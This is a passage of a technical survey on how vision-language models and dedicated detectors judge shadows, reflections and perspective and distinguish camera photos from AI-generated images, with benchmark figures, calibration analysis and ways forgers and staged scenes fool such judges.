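The last section suggested rendering a scene twice, with only one physical relation changed. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, did this on a larger scale. They used Mitsuba 3, a program that simulates light, to render 500 families of simple indoor scenes. Each family has one clean picture and ten pictures with one violation each:

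- **Shadows:** a wrong direction, a missing shadow, a missing dark line where the object touches the floor, or a shadow that doesn't match the shading on the object.
- **Reflections and highlights:** a missing reflection, one at the wrong angle, one showing the wrong object, or a highlight in the wrong place.
- **Position:** an object that floats, or one that hides something in front of it.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether a picture was consistent, name any violation, draw a box around it and explain it.

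Without further training, LLaVA-1.5-7B flagged 97% of the pictures with violations, but also 98% of the clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 88%, but ten out of eleven pictures contain a violation, so answering "violation" every time would have scored 91%.

The researchers then adapted each model on 300 of the scene families. On new scenes, the adapted LLaVA flagged 99.6% of the violations and accepted 85.8% of the clean pictures. The second rate is still low for most practical uses. If a shop received 1,000 photos, 100 of them with violations, a model with these rates would flag nearly all 100 bad photos and about 128 of the 900 good ones.

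Naming the violation was harder. The main score here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all eleven labels, including "clean". Among the adapted models, LLaVA scored 64.0%, InternVL3.5 scored 66.0% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 67.8%.

To find out what LLaVA had learned, Esfahani and colleagues tested it on two harder sets of pictures. One had unfamiliar shapes, materials and lighting. The other looked like the training pictures, but the researchers had produced the violations by a different method. For instance, they could create a wrong shadow by changing the geometry of the light or by transferring a shadow from a second rendering, and the training pictures used only one of these methods.

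| Judge and pictures | Clean or not (macro-F1) | Which violation (macro-F1) | Explanation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, new scenes | 94.8% | 64.0% | 77.4% |
| LLaVA, unfamiliar appearance | 86.7% | 52.4% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA, unfamiliar way of making the violation | 77.9% | 40.8% | 58.9% |
| People, new scenes | 96.0% | 82.0% | 91.0% |

A wrong shadow is equally wrong whichever method produced it. If the model had learned only the physical rule, changing the method should have made little difference, but it lowered the score by 23 points. The model must have relied partly on traces the method left in the image. Removing a shadow can leave a smooth patch or a bright rim, and transferring one can leave a visible edge. In training, these traces always came with the violation, so the model could use them instead of the physics. It didn't rely on them completely, because 40.8% is still far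 above the 1.2% that the unadapted model scored on new scenes.

The human scores are the majority judgments of three people who each looked at 220 pictures. In familiar kinds of pictures, LLaVA was almost as good as they were at detecting that something was wrong, but much worse at identifying what it was. The researchers didn't test people on the two harder sets. There is less reason to expect a large drop for people, since they hadn't trained on the first method, but this is a guess.

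These people did far better than the ones who judged lampposts. The two results are compatible because a missing shadow or a floating object is a much more obvious error than a shadow that falls slightly too far to the left.

In an earlier trial with the same design, LLaVA correctly named every missing shadow, but only 12% of the shadows with a wrong direction and none of those that didn't match the object's shading. Morita and colleagues found the same weakness. Esfahani and colleagues say that the model confused closely related categories, for example by labelling impossible overlaps as floating objects. Their table contradicts this, because the scores for "floating object" imply that the model was almost always right when it used that label.

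### Training a model to judge plausibility

Adapting a model can help a lot when the pictures stay similar. In *Physical Plausibility Reasoning via HCM-GRPO*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to screen generated product pictures for an online pharmacy. The model sees a real photo of a medicine and four generated pictures of it, and must pick the ones without errors such as distorted packaging, wrong shadows, floating boxes or invented extra parts.

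The researchers first trained small models on written examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which the models try answers and learn to repeat the ones that earn higher rewards. If pictures A and C are the acceptable ones, answering "A and C" earns 1 and answering "A" earns 0.5. Answering "A and B" earns 0, because choosing B would put a faulty picture on the website. In the last phase, the models practiced more on the questions they had answered wrongly at the start.

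The best version, with 3 billion parameters, scored 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 44%. On the questions about shadows, the three models scored 70%, 51% and 39%. Asking the large models to reason step by step lowered their scores, as it did in the shadow test. GPT-5.2 fell to 43% and Gemini 3 Pro to 37%.

The scoring is lenient, because an answer counts as correct if every selected picture is acceptable, even if the model missed other acceptable ones. When the researchers required the complete set, the 2-billion-parameter version's score dropped from 65% to 45%. The training and test pictures also came from the same pipeline, with the same image generator and a small stock of backgrounds. Given LLaVA's result, it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to pictures from another generator. Esfahani and colleagues ran a similar test of their own model on PICABench's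 edited pictures. It answered only 39% of the questions correctly, and 49% after training on 20,000 similar examples.

### Giving the model tools

A model that can't judge a shadow directly might do better by comparing it with a generated one. Morita and colleagues had each open model prompt an image generator to draw the missing shadow, then choose which of two candidate pictures matched the drawing. This raised the average score from 51% to 74%, and the best model reached 90%, about the same as people. The generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, drew the shadow in the right direction in 86% of the scenes. But this method only suits large errors, because the drawn shadow is an estimate and may be less accurate than a careful forger's.

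*WeVisForensics* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects generated videos by dividing the work among several models. A main model, the investigator, first examines up to 16 frames from across the video. It then sends a section of the video to a specialised inspector, reads the report, and either gives a verdict or requests another inspection, up to four in total. The inspectors cover appearance, physical motion, common sense and on-screen text, and separate tools analyse the sound.

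The system correctly distinguished real videos from generated ones 95.2% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 86.2% for the best earlier detector. It can do so by spotting a waxy face or a malformed letter, so this accuracy doesn't measure whether it can detect impossible light. Its appearance inspector judges shadows and reflections by looking at two frames per second, without marking points or computing where lines meet.

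The text inspector comes closer to a measurement. Ordinary text-recognition software finds the lettering, and the inspector examines enlarged crops of it one by one. If the inspector calls the text suspicious without having labelled at least one crop as warped or degraded, the program changes the verdict to "inconclusive". A shadow inspector could follow a similar rule and report an inconsistency only if it can supply the wedges that do not overlap.

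Measurements help only if the model can detect when they are wrong. Yin and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-9B distance readings from a depth camera along with the ordinary picture. Its overall score hardly changed, but its score on questions about whether a movement risked a collision fell from 53% to 36%. A depth camera measures the whole path of light reflected by a mirror, so it places a reflected chair behind the glass. The model apparently treated these readings as correct. A geometric tool would carry the same risk if a model applied it to a curved mirror or to a room with two lamps.

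### Does the explanation match what decided the verdict?

When a multimodal model rejects a photo with the explanation that "the shadow points the wrong way", the shadow may in fact point the wrong way, and that error may also be what led the model to its verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the actual basis for the verdict. An unfaithful explanation can still be true of the picture, but it misleads the reader about what the model can detect in other pictures.

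Esfahani and colleagues measured only the first property. Three people checked whether each explanation named the violated relation and its visible consequence. They judged 77% of LLaVA's explanations correct on new scenes, and 59% when the violations came from an unfamiliar method. The researchers leave faithfulness to future work, but their setup gives some reason to doubt it, because the training explanations came from templates attached to each violation. A model could detect a missing shadow from the smooth patch left in its place, then write the standard sentence about an object that casts no shadow. That sentence would be true but would not mention the patch the model had relied on.

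A variation on the shadow test shows how such a mismatch can arise. Morita and colleagues rotated only the shadow, and the models' accuracy in picking the correct picture rose to 64%. But a rotated shadow also has a shape that the object could not cast. When the researchers redrew the shadows to fit the new direction, accuracy fell to 52%. A model that cited the shadow's direction to explain its choices would have described both sets of pictures correctly, even though the direction hardly influenced its answers.

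This is even clearer for the models that picked the same side in nearly every trial. If a model still picks the same side after the two pictures are swapped, nothing it says about their shadows can explain its choice.

A tester could check directly whether an explanation is faithful by correcting the error named in it, changing nothing else, and asking again. If the verdict stays the same, it was based on something else. The tester could also leave the error in place and remove other possible clues, such as a halo around the edge.

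Systems with separate inspectors allow a partial version of this test, because the inspectors write their reports before the verdict. When Du and colleagues replaced the inspectors with better-trained ones and kept the same investigator, average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.2%, so the reports influence at least some verdicts. But the investigator also sees frames of the video, and may often have reached the same verdict without the reports. Human reviewers found flaws in 30.5% of the original inspectors' reports and 8.0% of the better-trained inspectors' reports, but these rates again measure only whether the reports are correct. An inspector that reports an unnatural shadow may have reacted to the texture of the pavement, just as a single model might.

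## How accurate are multimodal models at telling real pictures from generated ones?

Most people who upload a suspicious picture to a multimodal model ask whether a camera took it or an AI model generated it. The multimodal model can use any clue to answer, including an odd texture, garbled lettering or a watermark. It might therefore do well even if it judges shadows badly, just as LLaVA could spot altered scenes from the traces the alteration had left.

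### Two hundred photos and their generated counterparts

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested multimodal models on the kind of photo people submit in small civil disputes. They collected 200 authentic pictures, 20 in each of ten categories, such as car damage, spoiled food, receipts and parcels left at a door. They left out studio-quality shots and kept pictures with motion blur or poor framing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a description of each photo, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. The researchers kept all 1,200 generated pictures instead of selecting the best.

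They then recruited 136 people without forensic training. Each person saw ten authentic and ten generated pictures, labelled each one "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Four multimodal models answered the same questions about all 1,400 pictures. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures that each judge called synthetic. The last row shows the percentage of authentic pictures that each called real. The percentages exclude "unsure" answers.

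| Pictures from | People | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
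| All six generators | 65.4 | 57.8 | 53.8 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| A camera (accepted) | 64.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

People were right 64.8% of the time, and they mistook authentic pictures for generated ones about as often as the reverse. The models never rejected an authentic picture, but on average they detected only 44.1% of the generated ones, and only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

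Overall accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of real and generated pictures. GPT-5.1 was right 41.9% of the time, less often than a coin toss, on a test where six out of seven pictures were generated and always answering "real" would have scored 14%. People saw equal numbers of each kind. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a fairer comparison. It is 78.9% for Gemini-3-Flash, 66.1% for GPT-5.1 and 64.8% for people. The models' lead comes from the easier generators. When all the generated pictures are from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the average model scores 53% and people score 56%, both close to guessing.

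People and models also had trouble with different kinds of pictures. People mistook 51.3% of the authentic receipts for generated ones, often because of creases and warping, which are normal for thermal paper. Gemini-3-Flash did best on receipts, getting 90% right. People were less suspicious of damaged electronics and missed 43.1% of the generated ones.

### A high bar for calling a picture generated

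A model can be thought of as giving each picture a suspicion score and calling it generated if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models' thresholds are very high. They suggest that training may penalise a model for confidently calling a real picture fake, and that the training data may contain few pictures from the newest generators. Lowering the threshold could correct for the penalty, but it wouldn't help a model that can't tell generated pictures from real ones.

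To test how well the models could tell the pictures apart, Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence into a single score, from a confident "real" to a confident "synthetic". The AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated picture scored higher than the authentic one, was 81% for Gemini-3-Flash, 78% for Gemini-3-Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1, 69% for people and 61% for Qwen3-VL. The researchers infer that most of the models have better information than their verdicts reflect.

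For the two Gemini models, though, the verdicts contain nearly all of that information. Gemini-3-Flash flagged 57.8% of the fakes and no authentic pictures, so every fake it flagged outranks every authentic picture, which accounts for 57.8 of the 81 points. The other 23 come from the 42.2% of fakes that it called real, so it must have ranked these correctly in about 55% of comparisons (counting ties as half), barely better than guessing. The same calculation gives 52% for Gemini-3-Pro and 63% for GPT-5.1. A lower threshold for calling a picture fake might help GPT-5.1 somewhat, but it would mostly add false alarms for the Gemini models. A finer scale might reveal more, since the models used only a small part of the seven-point scale.

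### Confident answers and stock phrases

Each model rated its confidence at 6 or 7 for at least 87% of its answers, and the most confident answers were the least accurate. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence 5 but only 29% at confidence 7. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy fell from 91% at confidence 6 to 51% at confidence 7. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7.

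The mix of pictures probably explains part of this reversal. If a model is most confident when it answers "real", and six out of seven pictures are generated, many of its most confident answers will be wrong. With a shop's refund photos, most of which are authentic, the same answers could look well calibrated. Users therefore can't infer much from a confidence of 7 unless they also know how common fakes are, and the result isn't a reason to prefer a hesitant model.

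The models could have answered "unsure", but three of them never did, and GPT-5.1 did so only nine times.

The models' written reasons were not much more informative. Tan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the reasons by type. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its reasons were stock phrases that fit almost any photo, including a good fake, such as that the textures looked natural or that there were no visible AI artifacts. The share was 79% for Qwen3-VL, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people.

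One generated picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models labeled it real with a confidence of 6 or 7, and GPT-5.1's explanation mentioned the natural lighting and small imperfections. About one in five of the participants' reasons drew on everyday experience like this, but the models' reasons almost never did.

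### Why a panel of models helps so little

Asking several models helps less if they make the same mistakes, and the four models here often did. On the 1,191 generated pictures for which all four gave a verdict, the models missed 56.1% on average. If their errors were independent, all four would miss 9.9% of the pictures (0.561⁴), but they all missed 38.8%. They also all caught 27.4%, compared with an expected 3.7%.

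Much of this overlap arises because the same generators are hard for every model. The detection rates in the table imply that all four models would still miss about 29% of the fakes if their errors were independent within each generator's pictures. So roughly two thirds of the gap between 9.9% and 38.8% comes from differences between generators, and the rest comes from individual pictures that several models miss.

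Gemini-3-Flash alone caught 57.8% of these fakes. A four-member panel would have caught 61.2% if a flag from any one member were enough, and 35.7% if three had to agree.

Adding a person is more promising. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. Between people and a single model, it was only 0.26 to 0.34. These figures may overstate the difference, because the study had just 1,308 human verdicts on 1,200 generated pictures. The human verdict on a picture was therefore often one person's guess, and random errors in such guesses lower the correlation.

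People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, while the reverse was true for 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on another 15.2%. When the two groups disagreed, the people were right about 64% of the time.

### Why the older detectors caught almost nothing

Tan and colleagues also tested three detectors built for generated images. UnivFD, published in 2023, detected none of the 1,200 fakes. CNNDetect, from 2020, detected 1.2%, and a publicly available detector called ViT-Det detected 9.2%. All three correctly labelled at least 97.5% of the authentic pictures as real.

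Detectors like these learn the traces of the generators in their training data, and newer generators leave different traces. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the published version of UnivFD on seven recent generators. UnivFD detected none of the pictures from Nano Banana 2 or GPT-Image 2, and at most 2.7% from any of the other five. The researchers then retrained it on real photos and pictures from Qwen-Image. Its average accuracy rose from 49.8% to 79.0%, so outdated training data was a large part of the problem. A newer detector, LTD, improved from 56.0% to 92.8%.

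Retraining helped much less with photos in which an AI model had changed only one object or area. On these, the retrained UnivFD had a balanced accuracy of 53.0% and LTD had 60.6%. Most of each photo was still as the camera recorded it, and the fakes used for retraining were all entirely AI-generated.

### Newer models, forensic models and commercial detectors

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on pictures that had circulated online. It used 600 generated or edited pictures whose origin a fact-checker, reporter or creator had documented, and 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects. Six of the systems were forensic models, meaning multimodal models further trained to detect fakes.

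*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers documents and screenshots. It contains 600 false notices, receipts, charts, chat windows and similar items made with GPT Image 2, along with 450 real ones for comparison.

| System | Kind | Test | Fakes flagged | Authentic pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General model | Yu and colleagues | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | General model | Yu and colleagues | 57.3% | 3.1% |
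| GPT-5.6-sol | General model | Yu and colleagues | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| FakeVLM | Forensic model | Yu and colleagues | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| UniGenDet | Forensic model | Yu and colleagues | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| Veritas++ | Forensic model | Yu and colleagues | 35.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | Yang and colleagues | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | Yang and colleagues | 12.7% | 0.4% |
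| GPT-5.4 | General model | Yang and colleagues | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Hive AI | Commercial detector | Yang and colleagues | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Sightengine | Commercial detector | Yang and colleagues | 54.6% | 5.6% |
| AI or Not | Commercial detector | Yang and colleagues | 53.7% | 6.7% |

(The text of Yang and colleagues' paper gives Claude's false alarm rate as 5.0%, not 4.0%.)

The cautious pattern is still common among these newer models, but not universal. Claude Opus 4.6 detected six times as many fake documents as GPT-5.4, with only slightly more false alarms. The commercial detector Hive AI did even better, so the failure of UnivFD and CNNDetect doesn't mean that detectors in general fail.

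The forensic models in Yu and colleagues' study did worse than the general ones. On average they caught 38.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the authentic pictures, compared with 51.9% and 5.6% for the eight general models. Model size may explain some of the gap, because several of the forensic systems build on small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Comparing each one with the same model before the extra training would be a fairer test of whether forensic training helps.

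Performance on older test sets poorly predicted performance on the circulated pictures. Yu and colleagues trained a signal-based detector, PE-518, whose balanced accuracy averaged 95.0% across eight earlier collections but was only 60.6% on the circulated pictures. Its AUC fell from 99% to 57%, so changing its threshold would not have fixed the problem.

Small edits were the hardest to judge. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 pairs, each made up of an original photo and a slightly edited version. The best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got both pictures right in eight pairs. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photo of a shop front and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

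### Why the tests disagree

The choice of generator can change a result completely, even when all the generators work from the same descriptions, as they did in Tan and colleagues' study. ForgeLens, one of the detectors Jiang and colleagues tested, caught 98.9% of the pictures from GPT-Image 2 and none from Nano Banana 2. An average over several generators therefore depends on which ones the testers included.

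Compression can also greatly reduce accuracy, especially for signal-based detectors. Jiang and colleagues saved their pictures as JPEG files at different quality settings. The accuracy of a retrained detector called DDA fell from 83.9% at quality 90 to 57.1% at quality 50, and LTD's fell from 93.2% to 78.3%.

Multimodal models seem to respond more to what the damage suggests about where a picture came from. Yang and colleagues made some of their fakes look like a scan, a fax, a phone photo or a compressed repost. Ordinary degradation made almost no difference on average to the commercial multimodal models, but their detection rate fell 11 points when the fake looked like a photograph of a screen and rose 9 points when it looked like a fax. The researchers think that glare and blur provide an innocent explanation for flaws in the picture. Hive AI did better than usual on the fakes that looked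 like screen photographs, catching 95% of them.

Detection also depends on what surrounds the picture. For 126 of their fakes, Yu and colleagues tested models on both the whole social media post and the picture cropped from it. Cropping lowered GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate from 61.9% to 34.1%. The general models' detection rates fell most when the crop removed both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark. Given a whole post with a Sora watermark, GPT-5.6-sol rejected the picture and cited the watermark. Without the watermark, it accepted the scene as plausible news footage.

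Knowledge of events can help as well. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Some models' training data may also include a famous fake and the article exposing it. A model has none of these advantages when it judges a private photo submitted for a refund.

The effect of the prompt's wording is harder to assess. Tan and colleagues asked whether a picture was a real photograph or AI-generated and allowed "unsure" as an answer. Yu and colleagues required a choice, counted any AI editing or enhancement as fake, and warned the models not to treat a lack of obvious artifacts as proof of authenticity, an inference GPT-5.1 often made. The warning may have helped, but the two groups also used different models and pictures, so comparing their results can't show how much. *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models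 and Fuzzy Decision Tree* (2026) varies the wording by combining six system prompts, seven questions and four answer formats into 168 prompts. A detection rate applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a casual "is this real?" may produce a different rate.

### How people do in larger studies

People did better in a much larger study. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports 749,828 answers collected from 50,444 visitors to a public website in 2024. In the main phase, visitors recognised 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the authentic ones.

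The generated pictures showed people and came from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Many visitors said they had noticed problems with anatomy, such as malformed hands. Tan and colleagues' lower figure isn't surprising, because they used newer generators and their pictures showed things like cracked phone screens and stained shirts, which don't have anatomical errors to notice.

Kamali and colleagues chose their 450 generated pictures from more than 3,000, and excluded from the analysis any picture that over 90% of visitors had judged correctly. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the prompts and generated at least eleven new pictures from each. The pictures they had originally chosen were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. Tan and colleagues used the first picture each generator produced, so a dishonest customer who makes a dozen pictures and sends the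 best one would probably be harder to catch than their results suggest.

Looking longer seems to help people detect generated pictures. When Kamali and colleagues randomly varied the viewing time, detection rose from 72% after one second to 82% after twenty. In Tan and colleagues' study, the fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth only 61%. But those participants chose how long to look and probably spent longer on the difficult pictures, so the randomised result is better evidence.

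*What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) tested 104 German-speaking adults on pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. They recognised about 68% of the generated pictures and 59% of the authentic ones, an overall accuracy of 63.7%, close to Tan and colleagues' 64.8%. Detection again depended on the generator, from 87% for Kolors to 29% for FLUX.1-dev. Each generator supplied only five pictures, so one unusual picture could shift these figures a lot. On the FLUX.1-dev pictures, people's more confident answers were more likely to be wrong, so misplaced confidence is not unique to AI models.

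### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a shop believes that a refund photo has a 90% chance of being authentic, and a model then calls it real. How much the shop should change its mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this verdict is for an authentic picture than for a fake. If any fake would have come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the average results of Tan and colleagues' four models give

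LR = P("real" | authentic) / P("real" | generated) = 1 / 0.941 ≈ 1.06.

A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.06 gives about 9.5 to 1, or 90.5%. The shop has learned almost nothing, even though the model may have reported a confidence of 7.

A "generated" verdict is more informative, but exactly how informative depends on how often the model wrongly flags authentic pictures. None of the four models wrongly flagged any of the 200 authentic photos, but the true rate could still be above zero. If it were q, the chance of no false alarms among 200 pictures would be (1 − q)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is a reasonable upper bound. Pooling the models' 800 verdicts wouldn't safely tighten the bound, because they all judged the same 200 photos.

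A "generated" verdict is about 4 times as likely for a fake from Gemini-3-Pro-Image (5.9%) as for an authentic photo (1.5%, the false alarm rate). Such a verdict would raise a 10% chance that a photo is fake to about 31%. If the true false alarm rate were only 0.1%, the same verdict would raise it to about 87%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 authentic photos with no false alarms.

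The next table shows the same calculation for other results, each starting from a 90% chance that the picture is authentic. Rows marked "at least" use the 1.5% bound.

| Judge | Fakes in the test | Chance it is authentic after "real" | Chance it is fake after "generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models (Tan and colleagues) | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 90.5% | At least 31% |
| Average of four models (Tan and colleagues) | All six generators | 94% | At least 77% |
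| One person (Tan and colleagues) | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 92% | 13% |
| FakeVLM (Yu and colleagues) | Circulated pictures | 93% | 13% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Yu and colleagues) | Circulated pictures | 96% | 81% |
| Hive AI (Yang and colleagues) | Documents and screenshots | 97% | 90% |

On pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, an untrained person's verdict of "real" is slightly more reliable than a model's, because people at least recognize about half of the fakes. Their verdict of "generated" is much less reliable than a model's, because they also call a third of the authentic pictures generated.

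A shop rarely knows which generator a dishonest customer would have used, so it can't tell which row applies. The two rows for the same four models show how much the generator matters. Customers can choose the generator, so the shop shouldn't count on them using one that is easy to detect.

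## Can a deliberately crafted picture or scene fool the judge?

Few of the fakes in the last section targeted a particular judge, yet the models that Tan and colleagues tested missed nearly all the fakes from the strongest generator. Someone who sets out to deceive can go further by crafting a picture to pass the tests, arranging a real scene so that an unaltered photo of it misleads, or interfering with the judge.

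### Forgeries that satisfy the geometry

The shadow test draws a line from each shadow through the object that cast it, then checks whether all the lines lead to one light. It doesn't check where along its line each shadow falls, so Kee and colleagues were able to defeat their own test by sliding a toy robot's shadow along the rays from the light.

Suppose the image of the light is at (0, 1000), the tip of a post at (300, 400) and the tip of its shadow at (400, 200). All three lie on one line. If a forger drags the shadow's tip 112 pixels to (450, 100), it stays on that line, so the test doesn't detect the change. If the forger instead moves the shadow's tip 50 pixels sideways, to (450, 200), the line from there through the tip of the post misses the light by 120 pixels.

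The first of these shadows would be correct if the ground under it were lower. The test accepts this shadow because the test doesn't take the surface into account. An analyst who knows that the floor is flat can also check whether the shadow's length and shape fit the floor. This kind of forgery produces a wrong answer to the first question, whether the picture is physically consistent, and that answer misleads people about the picture's origin.

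Forgers can check their own work with the test, so Kee and colleagues suggest combining it with other ways of estimating the light. This would make a convincing fake "more difficult, but never impossible".

### Rendered and repainted pictures

A forger who renders the whole scene in a 3D program doesn't have to correct shadows one by one. The picture passes the geometric tests because it is physically consistent, and it fools anyone who takes passing as proof that a camera took it.

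A forger can also render a single object and insert it into a real photo. A 2011 tool by Karsch and others does this by fitting the lighting to a rough model of the scene. Kee and colleagues call the result perceptually plausible, but its accuracy depends heavily on the user's input, so an insertion that looks right may still fail a measurement.

Pixel traces or a watermark may still reveal where such a picture came from. Repainting can remove those signals by having a second image generator redraw the picture with nearly the same content, replacing the pixels that carried the first generator's traces. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), a proposed framework for courts, tests such signals against six treatments, including repainting, compression and re-encoding by social platforms. Repainting can hide a picture's origin, but it corrects a shadow that points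 the wrong way only by luck, and the second generator may add errors of its own.

Some people may make fake pictures harder to detect just by writing more detailed prompts, without knowing anything about detectors. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes an experiment with seven image generators and 1,000 prompts, each written in three increasingly detailed versions. As the prompts became more detailed, a detector trained for the study became less accurate on pictures from multimodal models, but its accuracy on pictures from diffusion models hardly changed.

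### Real scenes that mislead

A deceiver who controls the scene doesn't need to alter the picture. For example, a customer can cut up a good set of sheets, photograph them, and falsely claim they arrived damaged. A judge that finds the photo unaltered and its shadows physically correct is right on both counts, but neither finding shows who cut the sheets.

Forced perspective is a subtler kind of staging. The photographer chooses a position that makes objects look larger, smaller or closer together than they are. *IllusionBench+* (2025), a test of how well models understand illusions, includes a photo of a man who seems to be drinking from an enormous beer can because another person is holding the can close to the camera.

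The illusion works because scaling an object's size and distance by the same factor leaves its image position, fX/Z, unchanged. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-centimetre toy car at 1 metre and a 4-metre real car at 20 metres both appear 200 pixels long.

The Ames room, named after the American scientist Adelbert Ames Jr., applies the same principle to a whole room. Suppose the back wall of an ordinary room is 4 metres from the camera and its corners are 2 metres to the left and right. With the same focal length, the corners appear 500 pixels on either side of the centre. A builder then moves the left corner along the camera's line of sight until it is twice as far away, 4 metres left and 8 metres deep, and makes it twice as high. The edges appear where they did before, but a person 1.8 metres tall is 450 pixels tall in the right corner and only 225 in the left. Someone who assumes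 the room is rectangular will conclude that one person is twice the size of the other. A perspective test won't reveal the trick, because the edges in the picture still converge at the vanishing points of a rectangular room.

A single picture often contains other clues. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses camera positions that make the smaller of two objects look larger, and notes that it may still be possible to tell from one image which is really larger. In the beer photo, the hand holding the can is as oversized as the can. Where objects touch the ground, or which ones are in focus, can also help.

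### How models handle misleading views

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested whether multimodal models judge a scene by its actual layout or by how it looks in the picture. The pictures are 3D renderings of simple coloured shapes on a grey floor. One item asks whether a pink cube is narrow enough to pass between two other objects. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is much closer to the camera and would fit. Appearances suggest the wrong answer, as they do here, in half of the 600 statements at medium difficulty.

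| Model | Correct when appearances are right | Correct when appearances mislead | Correct on misleading "does it fit" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 75% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 69% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than guessing on the misleading items about fitting through a gap. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, and a higher setting raised GPT-5.5's score on these items to 57%.

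The question closest to the toy car is which of two objects is taller. Claude Opus 5.5 answered this about equally well whether or not appearances were misleading, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini each did 17 points worse when appearances were misleading. These scenes have a visible flat floor, which a careful observer can use to work out distances, but someone staging a photo could leave the floor out of the frame.

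Models can also make the opposite mistake by judging distance from apparent size. According to *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), models that do this do worse when the farther object is larger.

Real photographs can also mislead AI models. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, collected 904 photos in which the scene looks different from what it is, for instance because objects at different depths line up. In one, a full mug of milk looks upside down because the milk's surface resembles the bottom of the mug. A deceiver could use the same effects, although these illusions weren't staged to support a false claim. On true-or-false questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 68% and GPT-5.5 52%. Another Gemini model drafted the questions, which might favour Gemini, although people then checked and revised them.

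The models did better with a guided prompt, which told them to inspect the visible evidence, then relate the objects to one another, and only then infer the physical state of the scene. It raised GPT-5.5's average on true-or-false questions from 51% to 68%, and Gemini's from 81% to 83%. Reasoning step by step had not helped models judge shadows, so the benefit of such guidance seems to depend on whether the model can extract the evidence.

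Illusions can also make a judge reject an authentic photo. Yang and colleagues' collection includes real scenes that look physically impossible, so people mistake them for artificial ones. The models performed worst on the group of illusions that includes these scenes.

### Photographing a print or a screen

A deceiver can also photograph a fake that is printed or displayed on a screen. The new file is an unaltered photo from a real camera, and a provenance record to that effect would be accurate. But the record would cover only the new photo, and what matters is where the fake came from.

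In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of recapturing 10,000 authentic and 10,000 generated pictures. They scanned or photographed prints of the pictures, and photographed them displayed on screens or projected. A judge still had to say whether the original picture was authentic or generated.

| Judge | Fakes flagged, original file | Fakes flagged, recaptured | Authentic accepted, original file | Authentic accepted, recaptured |
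|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 69% | 93% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 62% | 95% | 85% |
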